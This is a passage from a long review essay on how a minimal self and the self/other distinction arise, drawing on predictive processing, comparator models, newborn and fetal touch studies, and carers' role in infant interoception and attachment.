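Even if a model has a separate hidden cause for whatever the creature does, the creature may not represent that cause *as itself*. The philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack. After several laps, he realised that he was the shopper. He had been thinking about the right person all along, but only the thought "it's me" would make someone blush and start cleaning up. Wotton's (2024) master's thesis, *The Philosopher and the Beetle*, applies Perry's account of this difference to predictive theories of the mind.

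Perry's answer involves a "self-notion". It stores information that arrives by routes that normally carry information only about the creature itself, and it guides actions that normally affect only that creature. Signals about the position of one's limbs arrive by such a route, and scratching is such an action. By this standard, a hidden cause for one's own movements can represent oneself without reflection if it has the right role in action. *Scaffolded acquisition of a robot self–world distinction in a layered architecture model* likewise describes different forms of the self–world distinction, some without any insight into oneself and some in which the self can be a subject of thought.

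Wotton combines the self-notion with the standard predictive theory of attention. A rustling bush may hide a predator or only be moving in the wind, so a creature has to decide which prediction errors to learn from. It gives more weight to the errors it expects to be reliable and less to the others. According to the theory, this weighting is attention.

Suppose a beetle works this way. It eats and moves its legs using signals from its own body, so it has a self-notion. Those signals are sometimes wrong, so the beetle can make prediction errors about itself. If it can attend to anything, it must give more weight to reliable errors, including those about itself. Wotton then argues that a creature explicitly represents whatever it attends to in this way, because the information physically exists in the creature, has a meaning there, and is in a form the creature can read. It follows that the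 beetle can explicitly represent itself as an agent.

Most people would probably side with Daniel Dennett, who wrote that a hermit crab is built to acquire a shell but doesn't represent itself as having one. Wotton sees four possible responses: accept the conclusion about beetles, reject the theory of attention, reject Perry's theory, or deny that predictive processing describes every creature. Wotton leans towards the last, but stresses that the conclusion is fairly modest, since a beetle with an explicit self-notion still can't think "I am a mother".

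The weakest step is from attending to a signal about one's leg to attending to oneself as oneself. A beetle's wiring carries such signals only from its own legs, so it can act on "leg bent" without representing whose leg it is. A robot vacuum cleaner that gives its wheel sensors less weight on a slippery floor would also seem to meet the conditions. Wotton replies to a simpler version of this objection that an explicit self-notion requires more than a self-notion, but the extra requirement appears to be just this kind of adjustment.

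The result therefore mostly shows how little Perry's definition requires when applied to simple creatures. It isn't a discovery about beetles or a good reason to give up the theory of attention. It also gives Friston's argument little support, because a beetle could have a self-notion in this sense even if its model didn't distinguish what the beetle causes from what it doesn't.

### Viruses, vegans and others like oneself

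In *Am I Self-Conscious?*, Friston argues that self-consciousness requires more than a body that sends signals to its owner. The essay starts from the fact that living things keep returning to a limited set of states, which they can do only by keeping their "surprise" low. Surprise here is the negative logarithm of model evidence, so one can describe their behavior as inference. This applies to a virus, and even to natural selection, in which bodies are tested as if they were hypotheses about how to survive in a given place.

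Friston doesn't want to call evolution conscious, so he looks for a further difference between a virus and, in the essay's example, a vegan. He suggests that the vegan's model differs in reaching into the future, a property he calls temporal thickness. A creature needs such a model to infer the consequences of its actions, because they come later. The model lets it compare several possible futures and choose the action that it expects to leave it least surprised. Selection takes place between competing viruses, but with vegans it also takes place inside each individual, between possible actions. Friston proposes that consciousness is this kind of inference about "my" future, but adds that it remains to be seen whether the distinction is useful.

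This argument does not involve other people. Friston says that a creature that moves about is self-conscious if and only if it models the consequences of its actions, which an animal alone on an island could do. But in the section "Self and others", he adds that self-consciousness requires a model that can distinguish self from another. He reasons that a creature living among others like itself will learn that they exist, and that most of its model will then be about them. He then asks whether "self-consciousness" would mean anything different from "consciousness" if there were no distinction between self and other, "or indeed self and non-self". He leaves open whether a creature without theory of mind, the capacity to attribute mental states to others, would need the hypothesis that it is self-conscious.

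Whether the solitary animal is self-conscious depends on which of the two conditions is used, and the essay's conclusion leaves that open. There Friston says that active inference implies self-consciousness because "I am the author of my actions", and "especially when you are part of my generative model". "Especially" suggests that others add to self-consciousness but aren't necessary for it.

The conflict eases if "the hypothesis of a self" covers two hypotheses. The first is that some sensations are effects of one's own actions, which the animal on the island needs in order to predict what will happen when it moves. The second is that one is a single creature among several of the same kind. No other creature affects what the animal senses, so a separate class for other agents would only lower its model's evidence. Friston's claim that a creature will learn about others applies only if there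 are others to learn about. The argument from evidence therefore favours a two-way partition, into self and non-self, for an animal that lives alone. It leaves open whether a separate class for other agents would improve the model for a baby, who is rarely alone.

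## How a learner sorts its own effects from the rest

A baby first needs some way to tell which sensations it caused, whether its model should have two classes or three. A single sense isn't enough. When the image of a toy slides across a baby's retina, the toy may have moved or the baby may have turned its head, and the retina responds the same way to both. Physiologists call sensations that result from an animal's own movements reafference, and those with an outside source exafference. Telling the two apart is called the reafference problem.

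### The comparator

The textbook solution is a mechanism called the comparator, which works by prediction and subtraction. Suppose a baby turns its head 10 degrees to the right while looking at a toy:

1. The brain sends a motor command to the neck muscles.
2. A copy of the command, the efference copy, goes to areas that process sensation.
3. A forward model, which maps commands onto their sensory effects, uses the copy to predict that the toy's image will shift 10 degrees to the left.
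4. The image actually shifts 14 degrees, which leaves a mismatch of 4 degrees.
5. The brain attributes the predicted 10 degrees to the baby's own movement and the other 4 to something else, probably the toy.

In the last step, the 10 degrees count as the baby's own effect because the prediction came from a command. A match between prediction and sensation isn't enough, since the baby may predict just as accurately that a fan will go on humming, even though it doesn't cause the hum.

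A mismatch isn't conclusive either, because forward models make errors. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a moving toy's image shifts with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and that an inexperienced baby's prediction errors have a standard deviation of 2 degrees. A mismatch of 4 degrees then gives a Bayes factor of only about 1.3 in favour of the toy having moved. If practice reduces the standard deviation of the baby's errors to 1 degree, the same mismatch gives a Bayes factor of about 270. A comparator is therefore of little use until the learner can predict the effects of its commands fairly well.

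The comparator also relies on a distinction between self and other that is built in before any learning takes place, because the nerve fibres that carry the efference copy carry commands only from the creature's own brain. Woźniak's idealised fetus, which sorts its sensations by how well its motor commands predict them, likewise has to learn what its commands do but not which commands are its own. The account explains how a distinction that anatomy has already made among commands could extend to sensations.

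### Agents that don't know what they did

Some theorists doubt that people have or need explicit information about their motor commands. In standard active inference, the brain predicts how the limbs will feel, and reflexes then move the limbs until the prediction comes true. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) tests how well a simulated agent performs when it has no record of its own actions.

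The study compares two kinds of agent. An action-aware agent has access to its past moves, whereas an action-unaware agent has to infer them from its observations. The action-unaware agent starts with a list of every sequence of moves it could make in an episode. After each observation, it calculates a free energy for each sequence. Sequences that would have led somewhere else get a high free energy and become less probable. The agent picks its next move by weighing how well each sequence explains the past against how well it would serve the agent's goal.

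In the first task, ten agents of each kind had to reach the left arm of a T-shaped maze in three moves, without knowing at first where any move would take them. They had 100 episodes and 64 possible sequences of moves. The action-aware agents all failed in the first six episodes and succeeded consistently from episode 33, apart from a few lapses. The action-unaware agents became consistent at episode 36 and made a few more mistakes overall.

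The second task was to cross a three-by-three grid in four moves. Six of the 256 possible move sequences led to the goal. All the action-aware agents succeeded by episode 37 and all the action-unaware ones by episode 38. Both groups then got worse, and in some episodes fewer than half of the agents reached the goal. The action-unaware agents had the steepest falls. From about episode 60, more than 60% of each group usually reached the goal.

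The agents that didn't know their own actions were only slightly less accurate, but they needed much more computation. An action-aware agent keeps one set of beliefs about the past, while an action-unaware agent keeps a set for each possible sequence of actions, which means up to 256 sets in the grid. Each extra move multiplies the number of sequences by four.

The result qualifies the earlier example of the blinking baby, in which separating self from non-self was useless without a record of commands. A baby that can feel its eyelids close can infer that it blinked, so the record doesn't have to be a copy of the command.

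But these agents had a much easier problem than a newborn does. They could observe their own position directly, and their model already contained a variable for their own moves. Because nothing else moved in the maze, they had to work out only which move they had made, not whether they or something else had caused a change. A baby that relied only on the feel of its limbs would have trouble telling whether it or a carer had bent its leg. The study shows that a learner can manage without an efference copy if its model already has a variable for its own actions.

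### What moves together

Demirel, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2021), in *Distinguishing Self, Other, and Autonomy From Visual Feedback*, tried to sort moving things without a forward model. They simulated two robot arms facing each other, with a ball between them that could slide along a line. They moved both arms at random and recorded the movements of seven points, three on each arm and one on the ball. They then calculated how strongly the velocities of each pair of points correlated over 50,000 samples.

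Points on the same arm moved together, especially those on neighbouring joints, so the correlations formed two clusters, one for each arm, with almost identical patterns inside them. A learner can use these clusters to find two bodies, but to tell which is its own it needs the correlations between motor signals and visible movement. The signal to the joint at the base of an arm, for example, correlated strongly with the movement of all three points on that arm. This method therefore also requires the learner to have access to its own commands.

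Correlation failed to detect autonomy, the ability to move by oneself. When an arm pushes a ball, the correlation between their movements is the same in both directions, so it can't show which pushed the other. Demirel and colleagues therefore added a directional measure, which they call acceleration transfer. When an arm hits the ball, the arm slows down as the ball speeds up. The measure adds up these exchanges and ignores moments when both speed up together or either is hardly accelerating.

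Over 200 trials, one arm moved at random while the other reached for the ball. The ball received acceleration from the arms and never passed any on, which identified it as the only thing in the scene that couldn't move itself. But the measure did badly when the arms only moved at random, because jerky movements produced many false transfers. This may make it hard to apply to newborns.

Demirel and colleagues also had to make the two arms move independently, since arms that moved in step would have looked like one body. Babies and their carers often don't move independently, because carers rock the baby, carry it against their bodies, and copy its movements.

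### Timing and contingency

A learner can also measure how much an event depends on the learner's own actions. One simple measure of this contingency is the probability of the event when the learner moves, minus its probability when the learner doesn't. Suppose a baby sees its foot move 98% of the time when it kicks and 2% of the time when it doesn't, perhaps because someone lifts its leg. The contingency is 0.96. If the baby's father speaks just after 50% of its kicks, and in 20% of similar periods without a kick, the contingency is 0.30. The contingency is zero for a fan that hums whether or not the baby kicks.

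A baby's own body stands out because its movements depend almost perfectly on the baby's motor commands and follow them with hardly any delay. The father's responses are an intermediate case, so a learner with only two classes needs a threshold for what counts as self. Timing helps because a foot moves at once, whereas a reply usually takes a second or so.

Woźniak cites studies suggesting that infants discover during their first year, perhaps as early as the second month, that they can control objects they see. Those studies gave infants only a few minutes with each object. Infants can watch their hands whenever they are awake, and they control their hands much more reliably than those objects, so they may learn to recognise their hands even earlier.

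Newborns are sensitive to a related match, between what they see and what they feel. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) reported on an experiment in which each newborn watched a film of another baby while a paintbrush stroked them both. The newborns looked longer when the strokes coincided than when the strokes came at different times or there were none. Coinciding strokes had no such effect when the film was upside down, so the newborns weren't responding to timing alone.

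Filippetti, the researcher, said the result doesn't prove with certainty that the newborns identified themselves, but that the factors behind body awareness in adults are present at birth. The newborns did nothing to cause the strokes, so the experiment concerns which body is theirs, not what they had done. The baby on the screen was someone else, so a learner that took synchrony as proof of ownership would have mistaken that baby's face for its own, much as adults do with a rubber hand.

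Interoception offers fewer of these clues. A baby can kick and then stop to see what changes, but it can't start and stop its heart. Other people also alter much of what it feels inside, by feeding and warming it. The baby might instead learn that one heartbeat is always there, while its mother's disappears when she puts it down. According to *Self-Unity as Ground Zero of Learning and Development*, newborns' sensitivity to their own heartbeat can affect what they perceive. The signal evidently reaches the systems involved in perception, but that could happen without the newborn recognizing the heartbeat as its own.

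### Touching and being touched

When a baby touches its own cheek, it feels the touch on its hand and its cheek at once. Someone else's finger on the cheek produces only one of these sensations, and so does the baby's hand on a mattress. A learner can use this difference to recognise its own touch without a forward model or an efference copy. This method would fail if a carer stroked the baby's hand and cheek together, but that probably happens too rarely to matter.

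Babies get a lot of practice touching their own bodies and their surroundings. DiMercurio, Connell and colleagues (2018), in *A Naturalistic Observation of Spontaneous Touches to the Body and Environment*, followed four infants weekly from the age of three weeks until they could control their heads. In most sessions, an infant lying on its back made up to 200 touches to its body or the floor and reached as many as 18 areas. The infants touched their bodies more often than the floor.

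The best-known evidence that newborns respond differently to their own touch and someone else's comes from rooting, the reflex by which babies turn towards a touch near the mouth and open their lips. In *Differential Rooting Response by Neonates*, Rochat and Hespos (1997) observed five newborns and eleven four-week-olds. The newborns rooted more when an experimenter's finger touched their cheek than when their own hand did, while the four-week-olds did the opposite. Rochat and Hespos interpret both results as signs of an innate ability to tell the two kinds of touch apart, and suggest that learning and new goals explain the reversal.

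Touraton, Lejeune and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Self‐Awareness in Preterm Infants*, repeated the comparison with 27 infants born between 24 and 35 weeks of pregnancy and tested, on average, about a month after birth. They expected a stronger response to the examiner's finger but found one to the infant's own hand. The infants opened their mouths or put out their tongues for 35.7% of the time when their own hand touched them and 24.9% of the time when the finger did. The other three measures, including the full rooting response, did not differ significantly.

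An examiner guided the infants' hands to their faces. The infants made little of the movement themselves, so an efference copy is unlikely to explain the result. Feeling two touches at once could explain it, but so could differences in the touch to the face. The finger touched the corner of the mouth lightly five times, while the hand slid outward along the cheek.

There are also reasons for caution about the study's statistics and design. Touraton and colleagues planned for 19 infants and added ten more when the result was close to the significance threshold, which raises the risk of a false positive. Their reported p-value of 0.005 matches a one-tailed test, although the effect was the opposite of what they predicted. A two-tailed test gives about 0.009. The study also wasn't blinded.

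Across the two studies, researchers counted a preference for either the outside touch or the baby's own hand as evidence of discrimination. This is reasonable, since a consistent difference in either direction means the two touches affect the infant differently. But a hypothesis that fits both outcomes is hard to refute, and the samples are small.

### Before birth

Woźniak's account puts the first division between self and environment before birth, and cites a study of twins as evidence. Castiello, Becchio and colleagues (2010), in *Wired to Be Social*, used ultrasound to film five pairs of twin fetuses for 20 minutes at 14 weeks of pregnancy and again at 18 weeks. Added up over all ten fetuses, the arm movements were as follows:

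| Direction of movement | 14 weeks | 18 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Own mouth or eyes | 212 (64%) | 148 (45%) |
| Uterine wall | 87 (26%) | 84 (26%) |
| Twin's back or head | 31 (9%) | 96 (29%) |
| Total | 330 | 328 |

Movements towards the twin tripled in a month, while movements towards the fetus's own face fell. Castiello and colleagues say that movements towards others predominated over self-directed ones by then, but in their counts self-directed movements were still about one and a half times as common.

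Castiello and colleagues base their main argument on how the fetuses moved. Movements towards the twin lasted longest and spent the most time slowing down, followed by movements towards the eyes and then the mouth. Adults also slow down for targets that need more care, so the researchers conclude that the fetuses planned these movements and that contact between twins wasn't an accident of crowding.

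The increase in contact is weak evidence for this, because twins have less room as they grow. The difference in speed is better evidence, but it doesn't show that a fetus classes its twin as another creature. The speed could also differ because a twin moves, gives way when touched, and lies at a different distance from the shoulder than the fetus's own face. The uterine wall is a poor comparison, since Castiello and colleagues classed movements towards it as having no target. The measurements were coarse, at four frames a second, and only 58% of the movements met the criteria for the speed analysis.

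Reissland (2026), in *Can We Talk About Fetal Consciousness?*, reviews later studies of fetal touch. At 27 weeks, twins whose mothers were under more stress touched each other less, while twins whose mothers had more symptoms of depression touched themselves and each other more. Because stress and depression had opposite effects on touching the twin, a general rise or fall in activity can't easily explain the pattern. Reissland takes this as a sign that fetuses seem able to tell self from other, but says the basic difficulty in this field is still distinguishing reflexes from intentional actions.

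Another finding in the review is more directly relevant to the comparator. Between 24 and 36 weeks, fetuses open their mouths before their hand arrives in a growing proportion of movements, rising by around 8% a week. A forward model would produce this by predicting the touch from the command to the arm, but so would a fixed motor pattern in which the arm and mouth move in sequence. If fetuses still timed the opening to the hand's arrival when something slowed the hand, that would favour the forward model.

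### The order of development

The ability to sort sensations by movement is only the start of Woźniak's account, which has four steps:

1. Before birth, the brain separates the sensations that its motor commands predict from all others.
2. After birth, it applies the same rule to sight and hearing, and so learns to class its visible hands and the sound of its crying as its own.
3. In the second year, the child combines this view of its body with its model of other people, and learns what it looks like from outside.
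4. Later, the child extends the distinction to things it can't control by moving, such as its nationality or its beliefs about itself.

Mirrors prompt the third step. Between 6 and 12 months, infants treat their reflection as a possible playmate, but it copies everything they do and they can never surprise it, so their model of other people keeps predicting it wrongly. Ignoring mirrors reduces the error for a while, but the best explanation is that the figure is the child as others see it. What the child learns from this is quite specific to mirrors, since children take several more months to recognise themselves in live video, and until about the age of four to do so in a photograph or a delayed recording.

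This order is relevant to whether a minimal self needs a category for other agents. In Woźniak's account, the first two steps need only a division between self and everything else, while the third requires a model of another person. If the account is right, children make this division long before they recognise themselves in a mirror. The first step is the account's weak point because the evidence for it comes largely from the fetal and newborn studies. If the first division is innate, the account describes what children build on it, not how they acquire it.

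*Developmental origins of bodily awareness* is more sceptical about early abilities. It describes infants' representations of their bodies as fragmented and incomplete, and holds that the ability to represent one's own body emerges slowly, probably through experience. On this view, newborns could still respond differently to their own touch, but that wouldn't imply that they represent a whole body that includes the hand and cheek.

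### From telling apart to a model of oneself

A fish can cancel the sensory effects of its own movements without a hidden cause that represents the fish. The newborn studies mostly show that infants can tell sensations they cause from other sensations, which doesn't require such a representation either. To show that an infant has a model of itself, researchers would need evidence that it uses a single hidden cause to explain many different sensations.

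One test would be whether information passes between the senses. Suppose a baby tries to kick but a blanket holds its leg still. If the baby's model links the command separately to the feel and the sight of the kick, the missing feeling won't change what the baby expects to see. If both sensations depend on one hidden cause in the model, the missing feeling should also lower the baby's expectation of seeing its foot move. Passing the test would only show that the baby models its leg. To have a model of itself in Woźniak's sense, it would have to connect the leg with its hands, voice and face.

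Even adults may have more than one such model. Woźniak describes a 52-year-old man with a degenerative brain disease who couldn't point to parts of his own body, although he could point to the same parts of the examiner's. He could name any part of his body the examiner touched, and he pointed more accurately when he looked in a mirror. The disease seems to have damaged his sense of how his body looks through his own eyes, but largely spared his sense of it through touch and his knowledge of how it looks from outside. Woźniak treats such cases as preliminary evidence for several self-models in different parts of the brain.

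A learner could therefore acquire several divisions between self and non-self, one for each sense, and never merge them. Smith and colleagues' simulated agent similarly kept two or three copies of "bird" and could still name birds correctly. Infants with several small self-models might pass every test described so far.

*Self and Others* suggests a philosophical account of how a child could get from discrimination to self-consciousness. Early social interaction already involves information about the self and others, but only implicitly, in the skills that use it. The child gradually recodes this information in more explicit forms that other mental processes can use. Southgate instead proposes that infants form the concept of self partly to make sense of how other people's attention to them changes their awareness of their own bodily state.

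Young infants seem able to predict what someone else will do even when that person's view of a situation differs from their own. Older children find this harder because they have to ignore their own view. *Emerging Self-Representation Presents a Challenge for Perspective Tracking in Infancy* reports an experiment that measured how far infants' pupils widened, as a sign of mental conflict. Infants who recognised themselves in a mirror showed more conflict than those who didn't.

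The study's explanation is that infants begin to represent themselves at around 18 months, and only then have a perspective of their own that can compete with someone else's. If so, the newborns who rooted differently to a finger and to their own hand did so well over a year before they could represent themselves in this way. Infants who recognise themselves may simply be more mature in other ways, but the comparison still measures something that a fish's cancelling circuit couldn't produce.

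## The argument that other people belong in the most basic self

A baby can learn that its foot is its own by kicking, but kicking teaches it little about hunger because moving its legs doesn't put milk in its stomach. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris build their case on this difference in *Mentalizing homeostasis*. Young infants can suck, shiver, sweat and turn their heads, but they can't feed themselves, support their own weight or get away from something that burns them. Other people have to change the state of their bodies. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris argue that what babies feel about their own bodies therefore depends on what those people do.

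### Hunger, crying and feeding

Suppose a baby's blood sugar falls below the range its body can tolerate for long. Its brain detects the drop, and reflexes make it cry and kick. The baby feels bad, but Fotopoulou and Tsakiris see no reason to think that it can already tell hunger from, say, cold. Its father can't tell either, so he adds a blanket, and when the crying goes on, he tries a bottle. The baby senses his arms, his smell, his voice and the milk, and over the next few minutes the bad feeling fades.

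Only feeding can solve this problem, and the father has to do it. Revising its predictions wouldn't help the baby, because it would still starve if it came to expect low blood sugar. The baby also needs someone to feed it before it can test a prediction about hunger, whereas it can test a prediction about light by closing its eyes.

After many such episodes, the baby's model links one kind of bad feeling to milk and another to blankets. The father also gets better at guessing what the baby needs when it cries. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris propose that appropriate responses help the baby build a more accurate model of its own needs. By the same reasoning, a carer who answered every cry with a bottle would give the baby less reason to tell hunger from cold.

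Fotopoulou and Tsakiris hold that bodily feelings such as hunger, warmth, relief and pain form the core of the minimal self. If the baby's model shapes these feelings, and other people's actions shape the model, then other people shape the minimal self.

This step is the least secure, because the baby may feel hunger from the start and learn only what the feeling is and what ends it. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris accept that evolution has given humans specialised systems for bodily pleasure and pain. But they distinguish a physiological reaction from the feeling that develops out of it, and argue that other people shape the feeling. Much of their evidence comes from adults. In one experiment they review, people who anxiously seek reassurance felt less pain with an empathic stranger present than with an unempathic one. The presence of other people can evidently change how much something hurts, but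 a baby may still feel its first pains without their influence.

The baby's helplessness is also a matter of degree. Crying and kicking warm a baby and speed up its heart, so it can learn something about its inner state by moving. *An Embodied Cognition Perspective on the Role of Interoception* (Musculus, Tünte and colleagues, 2021) proposes that motor and interoceptive states influence each other and jointly build the minimal self. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris mostly leave the sense of agency aside for lack of space, so their argument applies better to feelings of bodily need than to the sense of having caused an action.

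### Three claims about other people

The idea that other people belong in the minimal self can mean at least three things:

- The developmental claim is that other people help cause a minimal self to develop, or help determine what it is like.
- The constitutive claim is that other people, or relations with them, are part of what a minimal self is.
- The representational claim is that a creature has a minimal self only if its model represents others as others.

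Only the representational claim requires a model that separates self, other and environment. Feeding could shape how hunger feels without giving the baby a model of its carers, just as parents' speech gives a child an accent without giving it a model of the parents. The constitutive claim doesn't require a class for other people either. Being a sister consists in a relation to another person, but a woman can be a sister without knowing that she has a brother. Similarly, a baby's self could depend on its relation to a carer even if its model puts the carer in the same class as objects such as the cot.

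The representational claim could also be true without the developmental one. If infants inherit a category for agents, as the work on core knowledge suggests, they could represent others before anyone has cared for them.

Fotopoulou and Tsakiris clearly make the developmental claim. They also use the language of constitution, writing that at least some parts of embodied subjectivity are "interpersonally constituted". Yet they deny that an infant without carers would lack a minimal self and be a kind of unconscious zombie. They say the real danger for such an infant is death. In their view, evolution provides the capacity for a minimal self, and development determines the particular quality of each infant's experience. But if a baby could have a minimal self without carers, even for a few hours, then relations with carers aren't part of what it takes to have one. At most, those relations are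 part of what makes this baby's experience the way it is, and that claim is hard to distinguish from the developmental one.

Some authors go further. *The minimal self needs a social update* (2016), a review of a book by the philosopher Dan Zahavi, questions the usual assumption that one should understand the self before turning to its relations to others. Bolis and Schilbach (2018), in *The self as a historical product of dialectical attunement*, look for the self in social relations instead of in the individual alone. Others use the word "constitutive" more loosely. *Development of interoception* (2026) gives the carer a constitutive role in the infant's bodily self, but describes a process in which repeated bodily contact lays the foundations for that self. This supports the developmental claim, but establishing the constitutive one would take a further argument.

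Fotopoulou and Tsakiris stress that other people's bodies, not their minds, matter early on, and they don't make the representational claim. They even suggest that a baby may experience some sensations from a carer's body as its own. If so, the baby's model has a two-way partition, with part of the carer on the side of the self.

Their wording sometimes obscures this. They review experiments in which infants of three to five months respond differently depending on whether what they see of their bodies matches their movements. They describe this as a contrast between changes the infants cause and changes in the environment, but count the results as evidence of an early "self-other distinction". The "other" here could be a toy moving in the wind, so the experiments only support a distinction between self and non-self. Friston treats distinguishing self from non-self and distinguishing self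 from other people as separate questions.

### How a merged pair could come apart

If a baby's model at first mixes its own body with its carer's, the baby must later learn to separate them. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris propose that carers make this possible by matching the baby imperfectly. For example, if a mother usually giggles when she tickles her baby, the baby may come to treat the tickle and the giggle as one experience of its own body. But sometimes she giggles at something else or tickles in silence, and each mismatch is evidence that the giggle has a separate source. On this account, such mismatches sharpen the boundary between baby and carer that close matching blurs.

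The best evidence for the blurring again comes from adults. In the enfacement illusion, people watch someone else's face being touched at the same time as their own, and afterwards they judge the other face to be more like theirs. The effect tends to be larger in people who are poor at sensing their own heartbeat. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris conclude that other people help to shape interoception, which later protects a person from confusing themselves with others. But the link with heartbeat sensing is a correlation and doesn't show how the boundary between self and other first forms.

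Zahavi and Rochat had reason to ask whether the article paid enough attention to development. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris acknowledge that they know of no systematic developmental studies of how affectionate touch contributes to the minimal self, and that their ideas about how children become aware of their inner states still need longitudinal tests. Zahavi and Rochat also ask how self-awareness and relations with others affect each other, which raises the problem of which comes first. A baby could learn from a mismatch between tickle and giggle that there are two sources, but not which of them it is. To work that out, it needs other evidence, such as the effects of its own movements. The carer may therefore help to refine the division between self and non-self without being what makes it possible.

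### Does the carer have to be a person?

If a machine responded to a baby's cries with milk, warmth or a clean nappy, and usually picked the right one, the baby would learn about its hunger through the machine's behaviour, just as it would through its father's. The argument from hunger therefore shows that a baby depends on something outside itself to regulate its body, but showing that this must be a person requires a further premise.

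Fotopoulou and Tsakiris propose touch as a candidate. Stroking the skin at 1 to 10 centimetres a second activates nerve fibres called C-tactile afferents, which respond best at the temperature of human skin. Other, faster fibres carry information about the object doing the stroking. A caress thus produces a signal about something outside the body and, at the same moment, a calming change inside it. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris speculate that because the two coincide, the baby's model binds them together and comes to treat the skin as the boundary between the baby's body and the world. In a study of nine-month-olds, heart rates fell when the stroking was within this speed range but not outside it. Three studies of adults found that slow stroking produces a stronger rubber hand illusion than fast stroking.

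Atzil and Barrett agree that carers help to build the infant's most basic feelings, but doubt that there is a special system for social touch. They explain the body's upkeep through allostasis, which means anticipating the body's needs and preparing for them. When a person stands up, for example, their blood pressure has to adjust in time or they faint. Infants can't do most of this alone, so they learn which sights, sounds and touches come before relief. A hungry baby might then calm down when it sees the bottle, before drinking. On this view, brain regions that regulate the body respond to human touch because the baby has learned that touch predicts a change in its condition.

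If the response to a caress is built in, newborns should show it before they have had much care. If infants learn it, the response should grow with experience, and a baby raised by the imaginary machine might respond to the machine's touch instead. The study of nine-month-olds can't distinguish between these explanations because infants that age have already had months of care.

Atzil and Barrett also say that infants learn a concept of "caretaker", which joins the sight and sound of a carer to the feeling of relief. This doesn't by itself establish a three-way partition, because a cause of relief needn't be an agent. A baby could form a similar concept of a warm bath. To count as a concept of another agent, it would have to support different predictions, for instance that the father will come from the next room because he has heard the crying. Atzil and Barrett call the caretaker concept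 important, but they don't make it a condition of having a minimal self.

Atzil and Barrett disagree with Fotopoulou and Tsakiris about whether the carer's mind matters. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris cite an experiment in which babies under six months old stopped crying and moving, and their heart rates fell, when their mothers walked while carrying them instead of sitting and holding them. A mother's thoughts about her baby presumably don't change when she stands up, so they attribute the effect to her bodily behaviour. Atzil and Barrett reply that mothers with postnatal depression often still provide physical care but are less attuned to their infants, whose social, emotional and cognitive development then differs.

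Neither comparison separates the effects of the mother's mind from those of her body. Depression can also change how a mother holds her baby and how quickly she responds, and her understanding can only affect the baby through behaviour of this kind. In any case, the dispute is about which features of a carer shape an infant. A mother's theory of mind might strongly affect her baby's development even if nothing in the baby's model represented her as having a mind.

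### Modelling two people together

Bolis and Schilbach (2017), in *Beyond one Bayesian brain*, welcomed the proposal but asked for more precision about the computations. They wanted explicit rival models of how inner and outer senses combine and how infants come to distinguish self from other, and they sketched a way to build such models. Bolis (2020) reprints the commentary in *'I interact therefore I am'*.

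In the sketch, each person has one set of hidden states that tracks the world and another that tracks their own body. These states drive movement and automatic responses such as changes in heart rate. The pair also has a shared state that depends on how the two people's movements combine. Researchers would keep this shared state only if the model with it had more evidence than simpler models that treat each person separately.

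The comparison is a good test of whether interaction matters, but it tests the researchers' model of the pair, not the baby's model of its sensations. Two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam affect each other's motion through the wood, so a model that includes this coupling will predict them better than one that treats each clock alone, even though neither clock represents the other. If a model with a shared state better predicted a mother and baby, researchers would know that they can't explain the two separately, but they would still have to find out whether the baby's model has a class for other agents.

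Bolis and Schilbach hold something close to the representational claim. They describe the brain as learning to predict its own activity, the effects of its actions on the world, and their effects on other people. They argue that conscious experience depends on this last kind of prediction, because people come to understand themselves by trying to model other minds. *Embodied Neuropsychodynamics of the Relational Self Across Space and Time* (2026) reviews similar accounts, in which the self emerges from predictions about how others perceive us. To make such predictions, the model must represent other people as perceivers, which is far more than the newborn studies have shown. If a minimal self depended on these predictions, newborns might well lack one.

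### Generalized synchrony

Friston describes the pair in terms of generalized synchrony, in which the state of each coupled system becomes predictable from the state of the other. The systems don't have to do the same thing. A mother may rock steadily while her baby gradually quietens, and after a while an observer can infer a good deal about the baby from the rocking.

A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose that each minute, a baby's arousal becomes half its previous level plus an amount set by how its mother is rocking it. If the process runs twice with identical rocking, but the baby's arousal starts at 8 the first time and at 0 the second, the gap between the two runs halves every minute and is less than 0.01 after ten minutes. By then, the baby's arousal depends almost entirely on the history of the rocking. If the mother also adjusts her rocking to the baby, they influence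 each other.

Friston connects synchrony with what he calls the closure of action–perception cycles. A baby's cry is an action for the baby and a sensation for its father. When the father responds with a bottle, the baby senses his action. Each therefore senses the consequences of their own actions partly through what the other does.

Synchrony could help a baby predict its carer before it has any category for carers. If the baby's own state carries information about its mother's, a model of its own state will also partly predict hers. This helps to explain how other people could shape a minimal self that doesn't represent them. Synchrony may also make it harder for the baby to tell itself apart from its mother, as it would have made the simulated robot arms harder to tell apart.

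### Mother and child as one evolving system

Attachment theory, which studies the bond between children and their carers, offers another way to describe the pair. Steele, Steele and Beebe (2017), in *Applying an attachment and microanalytic lens to 'embodied mentalization'*, applied it to the target article. Santaguida, Pagnoni and Bergamasco (2026), in *The fetus/infant*, combined it with active inference. They treat mother and child as one evolving system containing two models that adapt to each other. The relation is unequal because the mother already has a detailed model of the world, and the child takes up only part of it. The child is just starting to build a model, and most of what the child has to explain comes from the mother.

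Before birth, the mother's body supplies or filters everything the fetus senses, including her voice, her heartbeat, her hormones and traces of what she eats. The fetus doesn't need to do anything to stay close to her, but after birth the baby has to cry or cling, and it learns from how she responds. Santaguida and colleagues say that the infant builds models of its mother, of itself as an agent and of their relationship at the same time. The psychiatrist John Bowlby, who founded attachment theory, included the same three elements in what he called a child's internal working model.

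Santaguida and colleagues' main hypothesis is that attachment depends on both what a child predicts and how confidently. They measure confidence as precision, the inverse of variance. Suppose three mothers respond to 95%, 50% and 5% of their babies' cries. For a yes-or-no event with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the precisions are about 21, 4 and 21. The first and third babies can predict their mothers equally well, but the first learns to expect comfort and the third learns to expect none. The second can't rely on either. Santaguida and colleagues associate the first baby's pattern with secure attachment, the second's with anxious attachment and the third's with avoidant attachment.

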